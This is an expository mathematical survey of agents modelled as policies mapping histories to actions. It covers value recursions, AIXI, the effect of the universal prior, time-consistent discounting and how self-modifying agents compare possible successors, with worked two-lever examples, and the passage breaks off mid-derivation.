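# Agents as functions from histories to actions, and how such agents compare possible changes to themselves

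## Writing an agent as a function from histories to actions

In artificial intelligence and decision theory, an agent is anything that perceives its surroundings and acts on them, such as a chess program, a thermostat or a person. A mathematical theory of agents needs a description general enough to fit all of them. The usual choice is a function, called a policy, that takes everything the agent has done and perceived so far and returns the agent's next action.

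The standard theory assumes that an agent's actions affect only the world around it. That assumption fails for a program that can edit its own source code or a robot that can reach its own wiring, and a small literature covers what such agents would do to themselves. In this literature, possible changes to an agent are compared as policies, which are functions from histories to actions. If the agent is one function before a change and another after it, then an agent that can rank its ordinary actions by their expected results can rank changes to itself in the same way. The usefulness of this ranking depends on what a policy records about an agent.

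### The cycle of actions and percepts

An agent and its environment take turns. At step $t$, the agent sends an action $a_t$ from a finite set $\mathcal{A}$, and the environment sends back a percept $e_t$ from a finite set $\mathcal{E}$. A history $h$ is the finite sequence of actions and percepts so far, $a_1e_1a_2e_2\ldots a_te_t$. Before the first action, the history is empty, written $\epsilon$. The set of all histories is $(\mathcal{A}\times\mathcal{E})^*$, where the star means any finite number of action-percept pairs. For now, every action is a world action, something the agent does to its environment. An action that also selects the agent's next policy needs further definitions, in particular a set of names for policies.

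*Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) adds a belief, a utility function, a discount factor and a policy to this cycle. The belief $\rho$ gives the probability $\rho(e\mid ha)$ that the agent assigns to percept $e$ after history $h$ and action $a$. The belief may be wrong about the actual environment, but Everitt and colleagues require it to give every percept a probability above zero.

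The utility function $u$ gives each history a score between 0 and 1, with higher scores for histories the agent prefers. Ordinary reinforcement learning is the special case in which each percept includes a numerical reward and $u(h)$ equals the last reward received. A utility function on whole histories is more flexible because the score can also depend on the actions that led to the percept.

The discount factor $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much more early utility counts than late utility. A whole course of play is worth

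$$\sum_{t=1}^{\infty}\gamma^{t-1}u(h_t),$$

where $h_t$ is the history after $t$ steps. No single utility exceeds 1, so the sum cannot exceed $1/(1-\gamma)$, which is 10 when $\gamma=0.9$. The far future also fades out: two courses of play that agree for the first $n$ steps differ in total by at most $\gamma^n/(1-\gamma)$, or about 0.05 for $\gamma=0.9$ and $n=50$. Hibbard (2012), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, works with a close relative of this set-up and allows any discount weights that have a finite sum; powers of $\gamma$ are a common choice.

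The last component is the policy, $\pi:(\mathcal{A}\times\mathcal{E})^*\to\mathcal{A}$, where $\pi(h)$ is the agent's action after history $h$. Many authors instead let a policy return probabilities over actions, as *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) does, which covers agents that randomize. Randomizing doesn't raise the best value an agent can achieve, since some deterministic policy always reaches that value, as *Self-Optimizing and Pareto-Optimal Policies in General Environments based on Bayes-Mixtures* notes.

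A policy and a belief together fix a probability for every history. If each action in $h_t$ is the one the policy returns at that point, the probability is the product of the percept probabilities along the way,

$$\rho^{\pi}(h_t)=\prod_{k=1}^{t}\rho(e_k\mid h_{k-1}a_k),$$

and if any action differs from the policy's, the probability is zero.

### Two levers, two pulls

For example, suppose an agent faces a left lever and a right lever and has two pulls. One lever pays out with probability 0.8 and the other with probability 0.2, and the agent considers the two arrangements equally likely. A payout has utility 1, anything else has utility 0, and the discount factor is 0.9. Every utility after the second pull is 0, so later terms add nothing to the infinite sum. The actions are L (left) and R (right), and the percepts are 1 (payout) and 0 (no payout), so the history L1 is a pull on the left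 lever that paid out.

On the first pull, either lever pays with probability $0.5\times0.8+0.5\times0.2=0.5$. Suppose the agent pulls left and gets a payout. By Bayes' rule, the probability that left is the good lever rises to $0.4/(0.4+0.1)=0.8$. A second pull on the left then pays with probability $0.8\times0.8+0.2\times0.2=0.68$, and a pull on the right with probability 0.32. If the first pull fails, a second pull on the left pays with probability 0.32, and a pull on the right with probability 0.68.

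Hibbard gives an even simpler example, in which the history doesn't affect the probabilities. Percept 1 arrives with probability 0.8 and percept 0 with probability 0.2, whatever the agent does, so the percepts 1, 0, 1 have probability $0.8\times0.2\times0.8=0.128$. With the levers, a first payout from the left raises the probability of a second from 0.5 to 0.68, so two in a row have probability $0.5\times0.68=0.34$. Ignoring the first payout would give 0.25.

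A policy for this game must assign an action to each of five histories, the empty one and the four possible after one pull. Here are two policies in full.

| History so far | "Always left" | "Start left, then switch after a loss" |
|---|---|---|
| $\epsilon$ (no pull yet) | L | L |
| L1 | L | L |
| L0 | L | R |
| R1 | L | R |
| R0 | L | L |

If the first pull pays, the two policies act the same way. Under both, the probability of two payouts is 0.34, and the probability of a payout followed by a failure is 0.16. They differ after a first failure, so the probability of a failure followed by a payout is 0.16 under "always left" and 0.34 under the switching policy. Computing a single value for each policy from such probabilities requires a recursion over histories.

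### Why the input is the whole history

Most work on reinforcement learning starts from a Markov decision process. In that model, the agent sees the environment's current state, and the probability of each next state depends only on the current state and the agent's action (the Markov property). Bowling and Elelimy (2025), in *Rethinking the Foundations for Continual Reinforcement Learning*, observe that many papers open their background section by defining this process. They object less to the definition than to the assumptions that accompany it. One of these is ergodicity, roughly the assumption that the agent can always get back to where it was, so no mistake is permanent. Everitt and colleagues assume neither the Markov property nor ergodicity.

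Without those assumptions, any summary of the past may leave out information the agent needs. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) describes the history as a sufficient statistic about the past, meaning that it contains all the usable information, and states that no simpler one exists in the general problem. Even in the two-lever example, the latest percept is not enough, because the histories L1 and R1 end in the same percept, yet a pull on the left lever is rewarded with probability 0.68 after L1 and 0.32 after R1.

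Treating the whole history as the state always restores the Markov property, but then no state ever recurs. *Towards a Universal Theory of Artificial Intelligence* uses complete histories as states and notes that, with rich inputs such as video, even a single perception usually occurs only once in an agent's life. Many learning methods estimate an action's value by averaging over repeated visits to a state, which is impossible here. The agent can therefore learn only through a belief that carries over from one history to others.

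Policies that use less than the full history are special cases of history-dependent policies. *History Matters* (2026) writes a Markov policy as a history-dependent policy with $\pi_t(h_t)=\mu_t(x_t)$, where $x_t$ is the current state. Because history-dependent policies include all Markov policies, the best history-dependent policy does at least as well as the best Markov policy, and the paper gives a two-agent example in which it does strictly better. Agent A can help agent B early on, at some loss to itself. If B's later actions depend only on the current state, they cannot depend on whether A helped, so A has no reason to help. If B can act on the history, helping can be worth the loss to A.

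Physical agents act on a memory of their past rather than a complete record of it, and this memory is also a function of the history. In *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?*, Yamin, Deka and colleagues (2026) write it as $M_t=f(h_t)$ and let the action depend on the past only through $M_t$, so two histories with the same memory lead to the same action probabilities. In the lever example, one bit of memory is enough. The left lever is better with probability 0.8 after L1 or R0, and the right lever is better with the same probability after L0 or R1. An agent that remembers only which lever is more likely to be better does as well on its second pull as one that remembers the whole history.

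*Policy Gradient Methods for Non-Markovian Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studies agents whose memory can range from one bit to the complete history. Such an agent recursively updates an agent state during the interaction and chooses its actions based on that state alone. Training improves both the update rule and the choice of action. If the state can hold the complete history, policies of this form can imitate any history-dependent policy.

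Yamin and colleagues prove a lower limit on how much a memory must keep. Suppose that good play under either of two hidden settings of the environment reaches the same visible situation with probability at least $p$, no later than step $T$ (counting from zero), and that the settings call for different actions there, with right actions better than wrong ones by at least $g$. If a single policy comes within $\tfrac12 p\gamma^T g$ of the best possible value under both settings, then its memory must be distributed differently under the two settings when it reaches that situation. This closeness condition is demanding. For the second lever pull, $p=1$, $T=1$ and $g=0.8-0.2=0.6$, so the margin is 0.27. No policy comes that close under both arrangements to an agent that knows where the good lever is, because always pulling the same lever first loses 0.6 under one arrangement, and choosing the first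 lever by coin toss loses 0.3 under both. The condition can be met in longer problems, where an agent can find out which setting it is in with little loss of value before the choice that matters.

### Learning happens inside a fixed policy

Much of the reinforcement learning literature uses "policy" for something smaller than a function from histories to actions. In *Position* (2026), which argues that deployed systems should keep learning, a policy maps the agent's representation of its current state to action probabilities, and a separate learning rule picks the policy from the history. Bowling and Elelimy divide the agent in the same way. After history $h$, the agent is in state $S(h)$, the learning rule selects the state-to-action map $\sigma(h)$, and the agent applies that map to that state. In this usage, an agent continually changes its policy.

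Together, though, these pieces define a function that sends $h$ to $\sigma(h)(S(h))$. It takes a history and returns an action, or probabilities for actions, so it is a policy in the wide sense. This function stays the same however often the learning rule switches.

Q-learning is the standard illustration. It keeps a table with an estimated value for every action in every state, usually takes the action with the highest estimate, and updates an estimate after each result. A simplified version for the two levers leaves out the usual look-ahead term and random exploration. Both estimates start at 0.5, ties go to the left, and after each pull the estimate for that lever moves halfway towards the result. The agent therefore pulls left first. A payout raises the left estimate to 0.75, and the agent stays; a failure lowers it to 0.25, below the 0.5 for the right lever, and the agent switches. If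 it had pulled right first, it would stay there after a payout and switch to the left after a failure. These are the five entries of "start left, then switch after a loss". The function from histories to actions is complete before the first pull, even though the numbers in the table change with experience.

Everitt and colleagues conclude that Q-learning and SARSA do not modify their policy, although their state-to-action maps change over time. Self-modification occurs when a different function replaces the old one, so that from then on the same history would lead to a different action. The researchers' examples include a humanoid robot that plugs itself into a computer terminal to patch its code and a Mars rover that runs into a rock and damages its computer.

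The boundary depends partly on how the agent is described. A theorist could describe the robot and its patched successor by one larger function that follows the old code up to the patch and the new code afterwards, and under that description the agent did not change. Abel, Precup and colleagues (2023) prove a theorem in *A Definition of Continual Reinforcement Learning* that supports a similar view. For any agent in any environment, there are infinitely many sets of other agents such that the agent's behaviour amounts to switching among members of the set, history by history. The switching policy for the levers, for instance, behaves like "always left" until a failure and like "always right" after it. Abel and colleagues take this implicit search through a set of agents to be the behavioural signature of learning, though they claim only that the agent acts *as if* it searched.

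An agent's actions do not show whether it learned something, replaced itself, or followed a rule that was there from the start. To distinguish self-modification from learning, a theory has to represent self-modification explicitly, by recording the choice of the next policy as part of the action.

### Many programs, one policy

Russell and Subramanian, in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, distinguish the agent function from the agent program. The program runs on a machine $M$, which at each time step takes the program, its current internal state and one percept, and produces a new internal state and an action. The program implements the function from percept sequences to actions that results from doing this for every possible sequence of percepts. Each program on a given machine implements exactly one function, but many programs may implement the same function.

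It is easy to write three programs that implement the switching policy. The first looks up the five rows of the table above. The second keeps two running estimates, like the stripped-down Q-learner. The third applies Bayes' rule and pulls the lever with the higher chance of a payout, choosing the left one in a tie. These programs differ in what they represent and how much work they do, but they are the same policy for two pulls.

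The three programs no longer agree when a third pull is added. If the left lever pays once and then fails, the second program's running estimate for it falls from 0.75 to 0.375, so that program moves to the right lever, whose estimate is still 0.5. For the third program, the payout and the failure cancel out, so the levers are tied again and it stays on the left. The first program has no row for this history. Programs have the same policy only relative to a particular set of histories, and agreeing on short histories doesn't guarantee that they will agree on longer ones.

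Writing an agent as a function from histories to actions leaves out its inner structure, but whether it also leaves out its speed depends on how the model treats time. Zimmermann, Henze and Cremers note in *Gödel Agents in a Scalable Synchronous Agent Framework* that in the usual turn-taking model, the agent and the environment each wait while the other computes. They distinguish adaptation, which is finding a better action for the same situation, from self-improvement, which is finding the same action faster, and the turn-taking model can represent only adaptation. In their framework, the agent and the environment run in lockstep. An agent that is still computing keeps emitting its last or provisional output, so slowness shows up as an outdated action.

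Russell and Subramanian get a similar effect by letting the function return a null action while the program deliberates. Their example is tournament chess on a personal computer. A program that searches the game to its end would eventually find the optimal move in every position, but its clock would run out first, so it does not implement the function that plays best under tournament rules. They call a function feasible for a machine if some program on that machine produces each output on time. Feasibility is much stricter than computability, which only requires that the output arrive eventually.

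The turn-taking model that Everitt and colleagues use leaves out how fast an agent computes its actions. They remark that some self-modifications are beneficial because they save computing time while leaving behaviour essentially unchanged. If behaviour is exactly unchanged, the agents before and after the modification are the same policy and have the same value. An agent in this model therefore has no reason to make this common kind of software upgrade, and explaining why it would requires an account of limited computing power.

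A function from histories to actions has very little structure, because it leaves out the agent's speed, memory use and mechanism. In *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment*, Abel, Bowling and colleagues (2025) observe that an environment is also a function from histories to outputs, so swapping the set of actions with the set of observations turns every environment into an agent. They credit the agent function to Russell and Subramanian, and suggest a stricter notion on which a system is an agent only if its inputs can influence its outputs and its outputs can influence what it observes. The policy "always left" would fail that test, since its observations make no difference to its actions. It still counts as an agent in the general theory, where every policy does.

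### Histories that the policy itself rules out

The two-pull game has five histories and two levers, so there are $2^5=32$ policies. Someone watching the game could tell only $2\times2\times2=8$ of them apart, because play depends only on the first lever, the response to a payout and the response to a failure. Any other differences are in rows that the policy never uses. "Always left" never starts with the right lever, so it never reaches its entries for R1 and R0, and the four ways of filling them in give four policies that behave identically.

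The belief gives every percept some probability, so a history is ruled out only if it contains an action the policy would never choose at that point. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* calls a deterministic policy consistent with a history if each action in the history is the one the policy prescribes given what came before. A statement holds on-policy if it is true for every history the agent's actual choices can produce, though it may be false for all others.

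Game theorists have used a definition with the same excess for decades. *Lecture 15* (Osborne and Rubinstein 2001), a set of course notes, defines a player's strategy as a function that assigns an action to every history after which it is that player's turn. In one of its games, player 1 chooses A or B at the start and, if A and then C are played, chooses again between E and F. Player 1 has four strategies, AE, AF, BE and BF. The last two specify a choice between E and F even though player 1 rules out that choice by opening with B. Osborne and Rubinstein observe that nobody would include such a choice in a plan of action, so a strategy must be something else.

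They suggest reading the idle entries as the other players' beliefs about what this player would do after departing from the plan. They acknowledge that this reading makes it odd to speak of choosing a strategy, because people do not normally choose what others believe about them.

Apt and Simon, in *A tutorial for computer scientists on finite extensive games with perfect information*, call the standard definition of a strategy "overdefined" and recommend reduced strategies, which omit choices for positions that the player's own earlier choices rule out. In the six-move version of the centipede game, where two players take turns to stop or continue, each player decides at up to three points and so has eight strategies, but only four reduced strategies: stop at the first chance, at the second, at the third, or never. The same reduction turns the 32 policies into 8 courses of play.

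Leaving the agent's own actions out of the input also gives the smaller number. Russell and Subramanian define the agent function on percepts alone, and so does *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*. Before the second pull there are three percept sequences (nothing, a payout, a failure), so there are $2^3=8$ functions, one for each course of play. Omitting the actions loses no information as long as the agent has followed the same deterministic function from the beginning, because its past actions can then be worked out from its percepts.

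The full definition is useful for working out what would happen if someone acted differently. Osborne and Rubinstein note that reduced strategies would be enough for Nash equilibrium, which requires only that no player has a better reply to what the others do. But to expose an empty threat, one has to look at what a player would do after a move that nobody makes, and this requires the idle entries. Similarly, a single agent that intends to pull left needs them to judge a first pull on the right, because it has to know how it would continue after R1 and R0.

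Self-modification adds a use that games do not have, because a policy that takes over partway through starts from a history that another policy produced. Suppose an agent pulls the right lever, gets a payout, and then switches to a new policy. If the new policy is the one in the table, it pulls right again and gets another payout with probability 0.68. The percept-only function "begin left, go left after a payout, go right after a failure" behaves identically to the policy in the table from a fresh start, but if it is installed after R1, it pulls left and its chance of a payout is 0.32.

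## Valuing a policy by recursion over histories

The value of a policy is the total discounted utility an agent expects from following it. This value depends on the history at which the agent starts, since a policy that does well after one history may do badly after another. It is defined recursively as the expected utility of the next step plus the discounted value of everything after that step.

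### The paired equations

Everitt and colleagues write the recursion with two functions. $V^{\pi}(h)$ is the expected discounted utility of following $\pi$ from history $h$ on. $Q^{\pi}(ha)$ is the expected discounted utility of taking action $a$ after $h$, whatever $\pi$ would have done there, and following $\pi$ from the next step on. In the notation used so far,

$$Q^{\pi}(ha)=\sum_{e\in\mathcal{E}}\rho(e\mid ha)\,\bigl[u(hae)+\gamma V^{\pi}(hae)\bigr],$$

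$$V^{\pi}(h)=Q^{\pi}(h\,\pi(h)).$$

When the agent takes action $a$ after history $h$, the environment sends back a percept $e$, and the history becomes $hae$. The agent gets the utility $u(hae)$ immediately. Everything later is worth $V^{\pi}(hae)$, multiplied by $\gamma$ because it starts one step later. The sum averages over the possible percepts, weighted by the agent's probabilities. The second equation applies the first to the action that $\pi$ returns.

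Neither equation has a stopping point, because the value at each history depends on the values at longer ones. Discounting keeps this from being a problem. Write $h'_k$ for the history $k$ steps after $h$. Substituting the equations into themselves $n$ times gives

$$V^{\pi}(h)=\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{k=1}^{n}\gamma^{k-1}u(h'_k)+\gamma^{n}V^{\pi}(h'_n)\right],$$

where the expectation starts at $h$, takes its actions from $\pi$ and draws its percepts from $\rho$. No value exceeds $1/(1-\gamma)$, so the last term is at most $\gamma^n/(1-\gamma)$ and vanishes as $n$ grows. What remains is an expected discounted sum,

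$$V^{\pi}(h)=\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{k=1}^{\infty}\gamma^{k-1}u(h'_k)\right].$$

Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, treat a sum of this kind as the expectation of one particular utility function on infinite histories, which lets them substitute other utility functions.

$V$ takes both a policy and a history as arguments. Anyone with a belief, a utility function and a discount factor can therefore compare two policies $\pi$ and $\sigma$ at any history $h$ by comparing $V^{\pi}(h)$ with $V^{\sigma}(h)$, even if neither policy would have produced $h$. An agent needs this comparison to decide whether to keep one policy or adopt another. The equations assume that percepts depend only on the history and the action, which excludes environments that respond to the policy itself. Once actions can change the agent, we must also choose which policy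 and utility function to use in the inner $V$, and Everitt and colleagues make this choice in three different ways.

### The value of each lever policy

In the two-lever example, every utility after the second pull is 0, so the calculation can start at the end. After one pull, a policy's value is the probability that its next pull pays.

The earlier calculation with Bayes' rule showed that the next pull pays with probability 0.68 if the agent stays with a lever that paid or switches away from one that failed, and with probability 0.32 otherwise.

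| History $h$ | $V(h)$ for "always left" | $V(h)$ for "start left, then switch after a loss" |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | 0.68 | 0.68 |
| L0 | 0.32 | 0.68 |
| R1 | 0.32 | 0.68 |
| R0 | 0.68 | 0.68 |
| $\epsilon$ | 0.95 | 1.112 |

The last row follows from the others. For "always left", the recursion gives

$$0.5\,(1+0.9\times0.68)+0.5\,(0+0.9\times0.32)=0.95,$$

and for the switching policy it gives

$$0.5\,(1+0.9\times0.68)+0.5\,(0+0.9\times0.68)=1.112.$$

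The unrolled sum is quicker to compute. Both policies win the first pull with probability 0.5. "Always left" also wins the second with probability 0.5, so it is worth $0.5+0.9\times0.5=0.95$. The switching policy wins the second with probability 0.68, so it is worth $0.5+0.9\times0.68=1.112$.

Of the histories these two policies can produce with the first pull, only L0 has a different value under each. L0 has probability 0.5 and the gap there is 0.36, so the policies' values at the start differ by $0.9\times0.5\times0.36=0.162$. Their values also differ by 0.36 at R1, but this doesn't affect the last row because both policies pull the left lever first.

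### Evaluating a policy and searching for the best one

A second recursion looks similar but has no policy in it. At each history it takes the best available action:

$$V^{*}(h)=\max_{a}Q^{*}(ha),\qquad Q^{*}(ha)=\sum_{e}\rho(e\mid ha)\,\bigl[u(hae)+\gamma V^{*}(hae)\bigr].$$

Hibbard defines an agent by a recursion of this kind, and uses a recursion that includes a policy to value possible changes to that agent.

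The maximising recursion needs only ten Q-values, two at each of the five histories, whereas finding the best lever policy by evaluation would mean valuing all 32 policies. The result is $V^{*}(\epsilon)=1.112$, so the switching policy is as good as any. Eight of the 32 policies reach this value from the start. Everitt and colleagues call a policy optimal only if it reaches $V^{*}(h)$ at every history, including those it would never produce. Only two of the 32 do that. Both respond correctly to all four results of a first pull, and they differ only in which lever they pull first.

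But $V^{*}$ is the value when every later choice is also the best one. If the agent is going to play "always left", the value at the start is 0.95, and $V^{*}$ is too high by 0.162. The error is worse when an agent compares successors. After L0, $V^{*}$ is 0.68 whichever policy takes over, so the agent needs $V^{\pi}$ to tell a successor that switches from one that doesn't.

### When a best policy exists

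Everitt and colleagues define $V^{*}(h)$ as a supremum, the least number that no policy's value exceeds, but there may be no policy that reaches it. In an example by Wyeth and Hutter, an agent can collect a reward only once, and the reward is $1-1/t$ if collected at step $t$. Without discounting, it is always better to wait one more step, but an agent that waits forever gets nothing. For every policy there is a better one, so none is optimal. If rewards are weighted by $0.9^{t-1}$, the best time to collect is step 4, for a discounted reward of about 0.547.

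Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Time Consistent Discounting*, prove that an optimal policy exists if there are finitely many actions and observations and the total discounted reward after step $t$ goes to zero as $t$ grows. They define the distance between two policies that first disagree at step $T$ as $e^{-T}$. Their model fixes each reward by the history and the action, so up to any given step only finitely many rewards can occur and there are only finitely many distinguishable ways to behave. If the policies in a sequence agree with each other on longer and longer histories, they converge to a limiting policy. These two facts make the set of policies compact, which means that every infinite sequence of policies has a subsequence that converges to some policy.

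Discounting makes value a continuous function of the policy. Policies that agree for a long time have nearly equal values, since they can differ only in a heavily discounted remainder. Because the set of policies is compact, this function reaches its maximum, so some policy is optimal.

In the waiting example, value is not a continuous function of the policy. Policies that collect at later and later steps converge to the policy that never collects, but their values rise towards 1 while the value of never collecting is 0. With infinitely many actions, there may be no best action even in a game that lasts a single step, for example if action $n$ gives reward $1-1/n$. Lattimore and Hutter note that without finiteness one would have to settle for policies whose value is within a small margin of the supremum. This becomes relevant once an action can name the agent's next policy, because there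 may be infinitely many names.

### One recursion over all computable environments

The belief in the lever example is a mixture of two environments, each with weight 0.5. If the left lever is good, "always left" is worth $0.8+0.9\times0.8=1.52$, and if it is bad, $0.2+0.9\times0.2=0.38$. The average is 0.95, which matches the value computed under the mixed belief. The switching policy is worth 1.412 if the left lever is good and 0.812 if it is bad, averaging 1.112. In general, a policy's value under a mixture is the weighted average of its values in the separate environments.

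Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter extended this average to every computable environment to obtain a measure of machine intelligence. Their paper, *Universal Intelligence* (2007), describes intelligence informally as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and gives a policy the score

$$\Upsilon(\pi)=\sum_{\mu}2^{-K(\mu)}\,V^{\pi}_{\mu},$$

where $V^{\pi}_{\mu}$ is the policy's value in environment $\mu$ and $K(\mu)$ is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes $\mu$. Each extra bit halves an environment's weight, so simple environments count most. The chess computer Deep Blue gets a very low score, because it does well only in chess and chess has a small weight.

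Legg and Hutter's measure has no discount factor. An agent with $\gamma=0.95$ does not plan much further than 20 steps ahead, and whatever horizon a discount factor sets, some task needs a longer one. They instead admit only environments whose total reward never exceeds 1. In one example, an agent plays on a playground slide. Resting at the bottom in cycle $k$ gives a reward of $2^{-k-4}$. Climbing gives no reward, but the agent slides down in the next cycle, and sliding in cycle $k$ gives $2^{-k}$. Climbing and then sliding gives more than five times the reward of resting for two cycles, but an agent that considers only the next reward always rests.

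Orseau and Ring, in *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence*, write the score as a single value recursion that starts from the empty history, with the weighted mixture of all these environments as the belief. The policy with the highest score is AIXI, a theoretical agent that Hutter introduced in 2000. With $\xi$ for the mixture, *A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026) defines it by

$$\pi^{*}_{\xi}(h)=\arg\max_{a}Q^{*}_{\xi}(ha).$$

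This is the maximising recursion with a particular belief. The same paper proposes an agent that learns to predict its discounted return directly from the history and the next action, without a belief about percepts.

AIXI is a limit on what agents could do. No computer can run it, because $K$ is not computable, and Orseau and Ring remark that an agent built to this specification would compute forever and never act. No agent has a higher expected reward than AIXI under the chosen weights, but AIXI doesn't get the highest reward in every environment, as Genewein, Franklin and colleagues explain in *From AGI to ASI* (2026).

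Unlike the lever example, the mixture includes programs that stop sending percepts, and Wyeth and Hutter point out that no algorithm can filter them all out. The usual recursion gives no value to anything after the stop, as if the agent had died. In their example, action 1 always gives a reward of 1, while action 2 gives a reward of 2 but has an even chance of ending the interaction before the reward arrives. With weights of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, always taking action 1 is worth 1 and always taking action 2 is worth 2/3. Wyeth and Hutter suggest treating the missing probability as ignorance rather than death, and valuing a policy by the worst way of filling it in. For a finite set of non-negative rewards that includes 0, they prove that this gives the same values as the usual recursion.

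### The ranking depends on the universal machine

The length of the shortest program depends on which universal Turing machine (an idealised computer that can run any program) interprets it. *Universal Intelligence* treats this dependence as minor. Any universal machine can simulate any other using a fixed program, so changing machines changes $K$ by at most a constant, which is small for reasonable machines.

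The lever example gives a reason for doubt, because a bounded change in the prior weights can change which policy is better. Let $w$ be the prior weight on the left lever being good. "Always left" is then worth $0.38+1.14w$ and the switching policy $0.812+0.6w$, so "always left" becomes the better policy when $w$ exceeds 0.8.

Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, prove a far stronger result. For any computable policy $\pi$, they construct a prior that makes AIXI follow $\pi$ until its prospects become very poor. They scale values to lie between 0 and 1 and define an environment that behaves exactly like the mixture $\xi$ while the agent follows $\pi$, but gives reward 0 forever once it departs. The new prior puts weight $1/2$ on this punishing environment and $\varepsilon/2$ on $\xi$. For $\varepsilon=0.1$, the punishing environment has about 91% of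 the total weight. While the agent follows $\pi$, both components predict the same percepts, so no experience can shift the weights between them. Departing from $\pi$ is worth at most about 0.09, because only $\xi$ can then contribute any reward. Following $\pi$ is worth more than 0.1 as long as its value under $\xi$ is above 0.1, so AIXI keeps following it.

Leike and Hutter can use such choices to bring AIXI's score, measured with the original machine, arbitrarily close to the minimum. They can also construct a measure on which any chosen computable policy, even one that does nothing, scores arbitrarily close to the maximum. These priors also refute a conjecture, recounted in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, that AIXI would almost surely come to act optimally in every computable environment.

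Leike and Hutter argue that excluding such machines as unnatural, for example by requiring short translations between the chosen machine and a reference machine, only moves the choice to the reference machine. The requirement may not even exclude the distorted machine, because the translations can be short. For $\varepsilon=0.001$, programs for the ordinary machine need only ten extra bits to run on the distorted one. In the other direction, the extra length includes a description of $\pi$, which is short for a policy as simple as "do nothing". Two machines can therefore differ by only a small constant in $K$ and still lead to completely different behaviour. Genewein and colleagues, who include both Legg and Hutter, now concede that the choice of machine may matter in practice.

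Pareto optimality compares policies without weighting environments, but it doesn't help rank them. A policy is Pareto optimal if no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. Leike and Hutter show that every policy is Pareto optimal in the class of all computable environments, because for any rival there is some environment that rewards the policy and punishes the rival at a point where the two diverge. Ranking policies therefore requires weighting environments, and the ranking depends on the weights.

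While AIXI follows its policy, its estimate of that policy's value converges to the true value, but its estimates for actions it does not take need not converge. An agent that considers changing itself is evaluating a policy it has not been following, so experience may never correct a mistaken prior about the change.

### Why the weights must be consistent over time

The recursion includes the next step's value, $V^{\pi}(hae)$, in the present value, scaled only by $\gamma$. This works only if, one step later, the agent weighs the remaining utilities in the same proportions as it does now.

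Suppose an agent instead gives weights of 1, 0.5 and 0.4 to utilities at delays of 0, 1 and 2 steps. It can have a utility of 0.5 at delay 1 or 0.65 at delay 2. The first is worth $0.5\times0.5=0.25$ and the second $0.4\times0.65=0.26$, so it plans to wait for the 0.65. One step later, the delays are 0 and 1. The 0.5 is now worth 0.5 and the 0.65 only $0.5\times0.65=0.325$, so the agent takes the 0.5, even though it has learned nothing new. The recursion fails because no single factor turns the later weights, 1 and 0.5, into the earlier ones, 0.5 and 0.4. The factor is 0.5 for the nearer date and 0.8 for the further one.

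People make similar reversals. Lattimore and Hutter cite evidence that many prefer \$110 in 31 days to \$100 in 30 days, but 30 days later would rather have \$100 at once than \$110 the next day.

The consequences can be much worse than a loss of 0.01. Lattimore and Hutter describe an agent that gives equal weight to the present step and the next one, and none to anything later. It can stop at any step for a single reward, which is 1/2 at the first step, 2/3 at the second, 3/4 at the third and so on. At the first step it prefers to continue and stop at the second, but at the second it prefers to stop at the third. Because its best plan at every step is to stop at the next one, it never stops and collects nothing.

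They prove that an agent avoids reversals in all environments exactly when its weights at each later time are proportional to its original weights for the same dates. If the weights depend only on the delay, geometric discounting is the only possibility, a result they credit to the economist Robert Strotz. Weights that depend on the calendar date are always consistent. An example is $1/t^2$ for date $t$, under which the agent looks ahead roughly as far as it is old. The recursion then needs a factor that changes from step to step. Leike and Hutter use

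$$V^{\pi}(h)=\frac{1}{\Gamma_t}\sum_{e}\rho(e\mid ha)\,\bigl[\gamma_t\,u(hae)+\Gamma_{t+1}V^{\pi}(hae)\bigr],\qquad a=\pi(h),$$

with rewards as the utilities, where $t$ is the date of the next step, $\gamma_t$ its weight and $\Gamma_t$ the sum of all weights from $t$ on. With geometric weights, this is the original recursion multiplied by $1-\gamma$.

Small departures from consistency do little harm. Lattimore and Hutter bound the loss by the total difference between the weights the agent uses at successive times, so rounding errors in a discount factor cannot cause serious reversals.

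An agent that knows its weights are inconsistent can treat its later selves as other players in a game. In the example with 0.5 and 0.65, suppose it could also take 0.255 immediately. A naive agent refuses because it expects to carry out a plan worth 0.26. An agent that foresees it will abandon that plan accepts, because refusing is worth only 0.25. Lattimore and Hutter prove that such a game always has an equilibrium, a policy from which no single self gains by departing, but there may be several equilibria with different values. The stopping example has two, one that stops at the first step for 1/2 and one that stops at the second for 2/3.

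If the agent can bind its later self, it does better still, because it can secure the plan worth 0.26 rather than the outcome worth 0.25. It would therefore give up as much as 0.01 of present utility to bind itself. It can do this by replacing the policy its later self will use, so an agent with inconsistent weights has a reason to modify itself even if its beliefs are correct and its utility function never changes. When valuing self-modifying policies, Hibbard replaces his general discount weights with a constant $\gamma$, which removes this reason.

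## Making the choice of the next policy part of the action

An agent can choose its successor only if its actions determine what the successor will be. The simplest way to model this is to make every action a pair consisting of a world action and the policy the agent will use from the next step on. Pulling the left lever and keeping the current policy is then a different action from pulling the left lever and adopting a new policy.

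In *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, Fallenstein and Soares (2014) define actions so that each one fixes both the agent's outward behaviour, such as a command to a robot's arm, and its internal state afterwards. Staying the same is therefore just one choice of internal state among others.

### Codes, policy functions and policy names

Orseau and Ring (2011), in *Self-modification and mortality in artificial agents*, describe a successor by its program text, or code. They divide the agent into a code, which the agent can rewrite, and an executor, which it cannot. At each step, the executor runs the current code on the history and gets a pair $(a,c)$, where $a$ is a world action and $c$ is the code for the next step. If the code never halts, or its output is not a valid pair, the executor performs a default action and leaves the code unchanged.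 The executor is imaginary and can finish even an infinite computation instantly. Each code is an ordinary text below a fixed length, which they expect to be around tens of kilobytes.

AIXI's recursion presupposes that the same agent will make every later decision. The initial code in Orseau and Ring (2011) instead works out what the next code would do. With a constant discount factor in place of their more general weights, the value of choosing $(a,c)$ after history $h$ is

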